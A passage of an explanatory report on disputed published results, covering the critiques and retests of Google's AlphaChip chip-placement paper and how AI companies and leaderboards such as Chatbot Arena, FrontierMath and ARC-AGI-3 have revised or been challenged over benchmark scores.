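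Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, ran no new experiments. He compared the original paper with Chatterjee's draft and the San Diego study, and argued that the findings of the two critical studies agreed wherever they overlapped. Several of his points rest on the 2021 paper alone. It omits how skilled the human designers were and how long they worked on each block. It leaves pre-training out of the running time. It reports better timing, although the program never optimised timing, and includes no test of whether the improvement could be due to chance. Markov also alleged cherry-picking and misreporting.

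Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and point out that the allegations of cherry-picking and misreporting first appear in Markov's conclusions, without evidence. They also note that Markov had not disclosed that he co-authored Chatterjee's draft, which he had presented as the work of a separate team, or that he held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the magazine, later attached an expression of concern to the article, saying it was investigating the article's content and the transparency of its disclosures.

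These are serious omissions in an article whose main argument is that independent groups reached the same conclusion. Markov and Chatterjee's draft should count as one source, not two. The omissions don't affect the San Diego group's measurements, which Markov had no part in making, or the points that anyone can check in the 2021 paper.

The other participants have interests too, though these are not evidence of whose layouts have less wire. Kahng helped create RePlAce, which the 2021 paper claimed to beat. Google uses the paper's method in its own products, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have since started a company, Ricursive.

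### The 2025 retest

The San Diego group answered the authors' objections with a larger study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025). An engineering journal accepted it in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review, and the group posted the accepted version in March 2026. This time, the group ran Google's method both from scratch and from Google's released pre-trained model. A commercial tool then completed every layout, including the wiring, so the results don't depend on the proxy cost.

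The table shows the total length of wire, in metres, for three public designs in an older 45-nanometre technology. Less is better.

| Design | Google's method, from scratch | Google's method, pre-trained | Simulated annealing | RePlAce (academic) | Cadence (commercial) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 133 macros | 4.65 | 5.00 | 3.98 | 5.13 | 4.06 | 4.68 |
| BlackParrot, 220 macros | 47.8 | 33.2 | 28.9 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 25.9 |
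| MemPool, 324 macros | 119.6 | 112.5 | 115.2 | 113.3 | 102.9 | 107.6 |

Cadence's tool used less wire than Google's method on all three designs. On BlackParrot, the pre-trained version of Google's method used 43% more wire than Cadence's tool and 28% more than the human experts. But Google's method beat RePlAce on Ariane, and its pre-trained version narrowly beat both RePlAce and annealing on MemPool.

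Cheng and colleagues laid out each design in two further technologies, for nine cases in all. Cadence's tool produced shorter wiring than Google's pre-trained method in all nine, and annealing and human experts each did so in seven. The timing results were closer. The pre-trained method had a smaller total delay than annealing in five of the nine cases in the results table (six according to the text), and a smaller one than Cadence's tool in three. These results suggest that Google's method usually produces longer wiring than the best alternative but sometimes better timing.

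The pre-trained method also uses much more computing time. For BlackParrot, it took about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than three for Cadence's tool. The human experts took under 12 hours for each design.

Timing results depended heavily on chance. Cheng and colleagues trained Google's method from scratch nine times on the same version of Ariane, and the total delay ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, while wirelength varied by only about 4%. This weakens any timing comparison on a single block, including those in the 2021 paper. But chance doesn't fully explain why Google's slowest signal beat the engineers' on all five blocks. If Google's method and the engineers were equally good, that would happen only about once in 32 times.

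### Four objections and the answers to them

Goldie and colleagues had four main complaints about the 2023 study. All four amount to saying that the San Diego group did not run the method as the original team had, but each identified a specific difference that the group could test.

Goldie and colleagues object that the 2023 study skipped pre-training, which they compare to testing the Go-playing program AlphaGo without ever having let it see a game. On Ariane, they say, a program without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. The San Diego group had said in 2023 that it couldn't repeat the pre-training because Google had released neither the 20 TPU blocks nor the code. Goldie and colleagues call this an excuse, since pre-training only means running the program on several designs. But Google had written in its instructions for Ariane that training from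 scratch gave results "comparable or better" than those in the paper, so the group had some reason to think pre-training was optional.

The retest partly supported the objection. Compared with training from scratch, Google's pre-trained model reduced wirelength in BlackParrot by 31%, a large effect that the 2023 study had missed. It reduced wirelength in MemPool by 6% and increased it in Ariane by 7%. Even with these gains, wirelength was still longer than with Cadence's tool and, on the two larger designs, longer than the human experts achieved. Cheng and colleagues also pre-trained their own model on variants of Ariane, and it did worse on the proxy cost than Google's.

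Outsiders still can't examine the 20 blocks used to pre-train Google's model. The model may do better on a new TPU block, which resembles those blocks, than on a processor designed elsewhere. Markov notes that in a follow-up study by Google's own team, pre-training on varied TPU blocks sped up training without improving the results, while pre-training on earlier versions of the same design improved them slightly. If the model does do better on TPU blocks, both sides could be right about the designs they tested, and the mistake would be to generalise from TPUs to all chips.

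One criticism of the 2023 study is that it used too little computing. It used 26 processes to collect the program's experience and eight graphics processors, compared with Google's 512 and 16. The retest used 256 processes but still only eight graphics processors. Cheng and colleagues justify this by citing a paper in which Google's own team recommended an eight-processor set-up and indicated that more collecting processes make training faster but not better. Cheng and colleagues therefore let the program run for longer.

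The San Diego group's best evidence that it gave Google's program enough computing power is a comparison with Google's published score. Google reported a best proxy cost of 0.787 for its own 7-nanometre version of Ariane, where lower is better. The San Diego group ran the program on the same design and got 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training, which would be unlikely with too little computing power. Simulated annealing reached 0.750 on that design, by Google's measure.

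**Training stopped too early.** Goldie and colleagues examined the four training records that the San Diego group had posted in 2023, and judged that none of the runs had converged, meaning reached the point at which a program stops improving. The group replied that Google's instructions for the code didn't mention training to convergence. Goldie and colleagues had the better of this argument, because the 2021 paper did say to stop training once the score had failed to improve by at least 0.5% for two hours.

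For the retest, Cheng and colleagues doubled the length of training and restarted failed runs at least twice, but some runs still never converged. Without pre-training, the method failed on MemPool in a 7-nanometre technology and on an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros. Of two runs with identical settings, one could learn normally while the other learned nothing. Pre-training fixed the failure on the enlarged Ariane, which again supports the Google researchers' view that pre-training matters.

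Goldie and colleagues argue that the 2023 study tested unrepresentative designs, because it used 45- and 12-nanometre technologies while Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres. They explain that at small sizes manufacturers have to print each layer in several steps, so space for wires runs out sooner. They suggest that the weights in the proxy cost may need adjusting for older technologies.

The retest added a 7-nanometre technology, an academic model rather than a real factory's process, and the results were similar. On the three designs, layouts from Cadence's tool used 15% to 31% less wire than those from the pre-trained method. Google's own version of Ariane is for a real 7-nanometre process, but the public files lack the timing information for a full test, so the group could only estimate wirelength. The estimated wirelength was 14% shorter with annealing than with the pre-trained method.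 Nobody outside Google has tested the method on a complete, modern commercial block.

Cheng and colleagues list each of these objections in an appendix and write "None" under "remaining gap". That is too generous to their own work, since they still used half as many graphics processors as Google and had no TPU blocks. They also left out a newer program for placing standard cells that Google now recommends, because they wanted to test the 2021 method. Still, they answer the objections well enough that differences from Google's procedure no longer explain the main result. To their knowledge, nobody outside Google had published a successful reproduction of the paper's claims by November 2025.

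One technical disagreement is about the proxy cost itself. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 layouts of Ariane by proxy cost and compared that order with their ranking by the final measurements. The correlation was 0.40 for wirelength and 0.09 for total delay, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If someone picks two of these layouts at random, the one with the lower proxy cost has less wire about 70% of the time, but less delay only about 55% of the time. Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar test in 2023 because it included only layouts that already had low costs. That objection is fair, because good layouts are harder to rank against each other, and it also applies to the new test.

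Researchers are still working on using reinforcement learning for macro placement. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (April 2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to do this but criticises it for learning inefficiently. The paper proposes learning the reward from human experts' layouts instead.

### The evidence from Google's own chips

Goldie and colleagues' best argument is that Google uses their method. They list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, as well as seven in Google's Axion processors. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says the layouts have improved with each generation. The chipmaker MediaTek announced in September 2024 that it would use AlphaChip in its development work, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI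 chip design platform AlphaChip*.

Markov suggests that Google may have used the method on unimportant blocks to support its own research, a practice called dogfooding. Goldie and colleagues call the suggestion absurd, because the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project, and say it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust. Their answer is convincing evidence that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, since Google would hardly put bad layouts in its main AI chip three times. It doesn't show that annealing or a commercial tool would have done worse.

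A blind study from May 2020 is more relevant. The engineer in charge of each of 20 TPU blocks ranked layouts produced by the new method, human experts and two commercial tools, without knowing which was which. Seven other experts then reviewed the rankings. The new method ranked above one tool on 13 blocks and below it on 4, with 3 ties. It ranked above the other tool on 15 blocks and below it on 1, with 4 ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about once in 20 comparisons, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 1 about once in 1,900.

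The San Diego group found the opposite with Cadence's tool. Goldie and colleagues don't name the two tools, because the vendors' licences forbid published comparisons, so Cadence's may not have been one of them. Later improvements to Cadence's tool probably don't explain the difference, because Cheng and colleagues got similar layouts for Ariane from three versions of it, the oldest from 2019. According to Markov, Chatterjee's lawsuit alleges that Google had obtained better results with commercial tools before it submitted the paper. Google's records could show which account is right, but outsiders have only the tallies and the allegation.

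### What disclosure would have settled

The dispute is about both whether the method generally beats existing tools and whether the figures for the five TPU blocks are right.

Results on public designs could have answered the first question without revealing anything about TPUs. If the authors had run the method themselves, they could have chosen the pre-training, the computing resources and the length of training, and their objections to the San Diego study would not have arisen. Specialists have shared such designs for decades. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, who has compared placement programs for more than 20 years, told Communications of the ACM that everybody has a "secret sauce", and that public designs let companies compare results without revealing it. On 18 public designs, he found that Google's method needed 35% more wire on average than RePlAce, while annealing needed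 17% more than RePlAce. His figures for Google's method come from the San Diego group's runs, so the authors' objections apply to them too.

Goldie and colleagues did publish some results of this kind, including the curves for Ariane, and they mention a follow-up paper that used designs from a 2015 contest. Markov objects that those designs have only a handful of macros each, which makes them a poor test of a method for placing hundreds. When Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results in 2024, the companies didn't supply any.

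Answering the second question would require someone to work with the five blocks. Google could have let a neutral engineer run annealing and a commercial tool on them at its offices, then published each result relative to AlphaChip's, such as "7% more wire". The San Diego group did something similar for its 12-nanometre designs, to protect the factory's secrets. Publishing even the number of macros in each block and the share of the area they fill would have helped outsiders choose comparable public designs.

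The critics' disclosure has also been incomplete. Goldie and colleagues say they asked the San Diego group more than ten times, starting in February 2024, for the netlists behind its 2023 results and never received them. The group released code and data with its later paper, and outside researchers have reproduced that paper's annealing results. But the group can't regenerate the clustered netlists from 2023, because the software that clustered the cells produced different results on each run. The group has since made the clustering repeatable by recording the random seed.

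### What each notice told readers

| Date | Step | What it told readers | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Nature* updates the code statement and releases the referees' reports | Where to find the code, and what referees had asked for | Which parts of the code were still missing |
| 20 September 2023 | *Nature* adds an editor's note | Someone had challenged the performance claims | The grounds for the challenge |
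| 21 September 2023 | *Nature* retracts Kahng's commentary | Kahng had changed his assessment | Whether the paper itself was wrong |
| September 2024 | *Nature* publishes the addendum and removes the note | More about the method, including the rough starting layout | What the editors had examined and concluded |
| After the critique appeared | ACM adds an expression of concern to Markov's article | ACM was investigating its content and disclosures | Whether its technical points were sound |

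The editor's note was a sensible first step, though a year was a long time to leave up a notice without details. An addendum also fits COPE's criteria if the editors found missing information but no serious error. Moshe Vardi of Rice University, a former editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, had argued in 2023 that *Nature* should either explain its decision to publish or retract the paper. Retraction would have been hard to justify, because nobody had shown that any of the figures for the five blocks was wrong. An explanation was a reasonable request, but readers never got one. The only published account of the editors' conclusion is the sentence the authors quote from a private letter.

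*Nature*'s decision also came before the retest, so it can't count as a judgment on it. The evidence now gives good reason to doubt that the method generally beats existing tools, but little basis for deciding whether Google's figures for its own five blocks are right. But readers of the two articles see an expression of concern on Markov's critique and no warning on the paper it criticises. *Nature* could correct that impression with a short editor's note: "The editors found no reason to retract this paper. Nobody outside Google has repeated the measurements on the five blocks. A peer-reviewed study in 2025 found that a commercial tool produced shorter wiring on public designs." If the editors or their referees saw the blocks in confidence, the second sentence should include that.

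## Correcting results published by companies and leaderboards

Companies publish scores in launch posts (the web pages that introduce new models) and system cards (the longer technical documents that come with them). Critics of these scores have no editor to write to, unlike critics of Google's chip-design paper, who could write to one at *Nature*. The company decides whether to answer, and it can change a number without telling anyone, whereas each of the journal's notices has a date. Leaderboards differ a little because the operator is usually a separate organisation that can rerun a test or change its rules. But operators depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and sometimes for money.

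### A launch post that changed within hours

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that listed the model's scores beside those of its rivals. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post and found that five metrics had changed by early evening. Some changed again the next day.

| Score | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Next evening |
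|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up, so lower is better. Most people couldn't open the post until late afternoon, and many of them probably saw Astra's rate listed as 2%. Anyone who quoted that figure and came back a day later found 4.2%. Without the archive, they couldn't have shown where the 2% came from.

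OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. It said it had made the fixes to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Such variation could explain the change in the hallucination figures only if the test is small. On 500 questions, the drop from 4.2% to 2% would be a drop from 21 errors to 10, and two runs of an unchanged model would differ by that much about one time in 20. On 5,000 questions, it would be a drop from 210 errors to 100, and chance would not be a plausible explanation. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of questions.

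Some of the changes were unfavorable to Astra. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health test. On OpenAI's internal version of a cybersecurity test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement over it look smaller. OpenAI later said that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and that it might restore the lower one. The archived copies are therefore good evidence that OpenAI changed published results without saying so, but weak evidence that it was picking favorable numbers.

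### What a critic can do without an editor

A critic should archive the page on the day it appears and again before publishing anything about it. The copy should include the footnotes and the system card, because these often contain the only description of the settings. Interactive charts sometimes fail to load in an archived copy, so a screenshot is a useful backup.

If the test has a separate owner, the critic can ask the owner to rerun it. This is often the best option for a private test, since the owner already has the questions, the answer key and a working harness. Owners also have reasons to care about misreported scores. In November 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, introduced a label for scores it had verified, explaining that self-reported scores are often based on different data and prompts, which confuses people who try to compare them.

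The critic can then publish the two scores side by side, with the model version, harness, question set and computing budget for each. Readers can often tell from these details that both scores are correct.

Finally, the critic can ask the company for a dated amendment that gives the old number, the new number and the reason for the change. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and that whenever companies revise one, he would like them to report what changed about the test. If OpenAI restores its older model's cybersecurity score, two sentences would be enough: "5 September: we changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 11.5% back to 5.5%. The higher score used a reasoning level that is not on sale." Companies have little reason to refuse such a request, though they are not obliged to grant it.

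### FrontierMath: 25% in December, 10% in April

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of new, unpublished mathematics problems. Other models had scored less than 2%. OpenAI's funding of the test then became public. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that a contractor for Epoch complained online that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the connection. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding until the day OpenAI announced o3.

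Besiroglu also acknowledged that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. The company had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch had a hold-out set that OpenAI had never seen. The critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded that OpenAI explain what it had done with the problems.

People who read "new and unpublished" would naturally assume that the developer hadn't seen the problems either, so they needed to know that it had, even though neither the funding nor the access shows that the score was wrong. The hold-out set is more useful than a verbal promise, which outsiders can't check, because a model that had trained on the other problems should do noticeably worse on the unseen ones. But it can detect only large effects. If a model scores 25% on 250 problems that its developer has seen, its score on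 a 50-problem hold-out set would have to fall below about 12% for the gap to be statistically significant.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch ran it on FrontierMath and got about 10%, 15 points below OpenAI's figure, and many people took this as proof that OpenAI had exaggerated. OpenAI's figure came from an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch's from a newer set of 290. Chance can't explain the gap, which is about four times its standard error for sets of those sizes.

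The gap could have more ordinary explanations than exaggeration. The model had changed. ARC Prize, which had also tested o3 in December, now reports in a note at the top of *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI has confirmed the released version is different. OpenAI had also let the December model use a great deal of computing on each problem, which can raise scores. On ARC Prize's puzzles, according to the same post, o3 scored 75.7% within the normal budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Epoch's newer set of problems may also have been harder, and OpenAI may have used a better scaffold. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower-bound score close to Epoch's 10%.

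The 25% was probably a real score, but for a model and compute budget that customers never got. A fair amendment to the December announcement would say that the released o3 scores about 10% under Epoch's conditions. ARC Prize did this well in its note, leaving the old scores in place and explaining why they don't apply to the product. Epoch deserves some credit for publishing a result that embarrassed its funder, although it should have refused a contract that kept the funding secret.

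### Chatbot Arena: choosing the best of 27

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site has no answer key and instead converts millions of these votes into ratings. A model rated 10 points above another wins about 51.4% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It reports that an undisclosed policy let a few favoured companies test many variants of a model privately on the site and publish only the best. It says that Meta, the most extreme case, tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

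When a company tests many variants and publishes only the best, luck inflates the published rating, just as it inflated the score of the best of 20 prompts in the earlier hypothetical case. Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and each gets 2,000 votes against opponents of the same strength. The standard error of each rating is then about 8 points. On average, the highest-rated variant will land about two standard errors too high, which gives the company an advantage of roughly 15 points over a rival that tests a single, equally good model.

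The operators, now called Arena, replied that this selection bias disappears quickly once a model is public, because new votes keep arriving. They are right that new votes dilute the bias. If the site pools 2,000 new votes with the original 2,000, the bias falls from 15 points to about 8, and after 18,000 new votes it is less than two. But press coverage tends to come in the first few days, when the bias is largest.

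New votes also can't remove an advantage that is real but narrow. If one of the 27 variants is chattier and voters like that, its rating will stay high, even though it may be no better at writing code or answering medical questions. Something like this happened with Llama 4 Maverick. The version that ranked second on the site was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when the site tested it. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, the company's former chief scientist, later admitted that it had "fudged" them.

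The critics also had an interest in the matter, because several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, they say they noticed that the site was showing Cohere's open model Aya Expanse to voters less often than commercial models. When they asked the organisers about it in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing several variants in private. They believe their questions partly prompted the policy statement the site published that December. Their tie to Cohere is a reason to check their figures, but it also led them to the problem, which a company that had benefited from the policy would have had little reason to mention.

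Arena's *Our response* set out several changes. The written policy would state that every provider may test multiple variants before release, and the site would mark retired models. If a provider had tested more than ten variants at once, the site would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A critique without a journal's backing led to these improvements within days.

Under the new rules, readers still can't see how many variants a company tried. The paper called for a limit on the number and a ban on withdrawing scores, while the operators objected to publishing scores for models that the public can't use. Publishing only the number of variants would avoid that objection, because a reader who sees "best of 27" beside a rating can allow for luck without knowing anything about the other 26.

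### ARC-AGI-3: one model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. In July 2026, ARC Prize published a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This puzzled OpenAI, because the model had finished much longer commercial games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's original, lower score to the harness, ARC Prize's software for running the test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again from a list of its past moves and some brief notes. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps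 the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

The settings roughly tripled the score on the public games, which anyone can play, from 13.3% with ARC Prize's harness to 38.3% in OpenAI's test, as OpenAI's title correctly states. News reports compared 38.3% with 7.8%, which suggests a fivefold increase, but the 7.8% is ARC Prize's figure for a different, "semi-private" set of games that it shows only to the companies whose models it tests.

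| Model and games | ARC Prize's standard harness | With OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | None listed |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

For the same reason, nobody had shown that Sol was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, as OpenAI claimed in The Decoder's report *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private games. Readers also can't convert a score on one set of games into a score on the other. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the public games are harder and that it expects lower scores on them, but Sol did better on them.

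François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, reasonably ruled out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings open to every customer if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings could make comparisons less equal. The choice of rule matters because a harness can affect the score more than the model does. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness Nvidia built took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

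On 3 September, ARC Prize announced in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its leaderboard would use both approaches. It would report one result from the standard harness, which is the same for everyone, and one from a "Provider Adapter", which uses the developer's own tools for managing memory. The standard result is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapter result is closer to what a customer will get. For Astra, the adapter mattered more than reasoning effort. The model scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning switched off, compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort.

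Because ARC Prize published the score at every level of effort, readers can also work out the likely reason for one of the changes Forlini found. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on this test, which is the adapter score at "max" effort, and the final post gave 99.9%, which is the adapter score at "high" effort. OpenAI says in a footnote to the post that it reports the best score at any effort, so it probably just replaced the "max" score with the "high" one.

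The wrong comparison spread anyway. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large gain. ARC Prize could do more to prevent the mistake. In late November, its *Results* table still listed 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, with no harness named beside either. Running GPT-5.6 Sol through the adapter on the semi-private games would produce a score comparable with Astra's 99.9%, if OpenAI still offers the model.

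### Three withdrawn mathematics manuscripts

A month after the Astra launch, OpenAI handled an error much better. On 6 October 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI announced the withdrawals and explained the reason in a public history file.

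Outsiders couldn't run the model, but they didn't need to run it to check a proof, because a proof contains its own evidence. A mathematician who finds a wrong sign can point to the line, regardless of which prompt or harness produced it. Someone who doubts a 2% hallucination rate has no comparable evidence to examine.

But readers can't check every claim about the model from the proofs alone. To turn 372 problems into a success rate, they need to know how many problems OpenAI gave the model and how many tries it had. Only OpenAI's records can show how much its staff helped. Finding a mistake in a long proof can take months, so readers can't infer much from three withdrawals in a day about how many errors remain in the other 719 manuscripts.

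The history file would work just as well for a launch post. It needs no editor and reveals nothing confidential, and OpenAI has shown it can publish one within a day.

### Whether any law requires a correction

The main AI laws do not require a company to correct an ordinary benchmark score in a launch post. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. Most open models are exempt from these two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". Providers of the most powerful models must also run evaluations that meet recognised standards.

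The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to its requests. A company that discovers a wrong score therefore has to correct its file, though the Act doesn't require it to correct the web page. Companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office, so a critic may benefit from finding one that relied on the score.

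California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon. Large developers must publish a summary of their assessments of such risks, with the results, when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This rule could apply to a wrong score on a bioweapons test, but not to one on a mathematics test. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, which would cover most honest mistakes. A company that repeated a wrong score after seeing proof of the error would find it harder to use this exemption.

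Companies made voluntary AI safety commitments in the White House accord of September 2026. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor might look at how a company approves the scores it publishes, but hiring one doesn't commit the company to correcting those scores.

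Ordinary consumer law may be more useful. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support and to notify customers about the order, which is very close to a compelled correction. Anyone can report a misleading advertisement to the commission, but it chooses which cases to pursue. A case is much easier to make when a company advertises a product with a single number than when it lists dozens of scores with footnotes.

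ARC Prize has unusually specific voluntary rules. The foundation accepts donations from AI companies but names every donor, gives none of them special access to its private tests, and doesn't let them delay a result. These rules would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath. Under its policy, the foundation promises to investigate if it has reason to believe that someone has manipulated a score, and it can remove the result, announce the removal and ban the developer. The policy has no procedure for honest errors and applies only to the foundation's own leaderboard. If a developer had already copied a removed score into a launch post, the rules would forbid showing ARC Prize's "verified" badge beside it, but the foundation could not make the developer take the score down.
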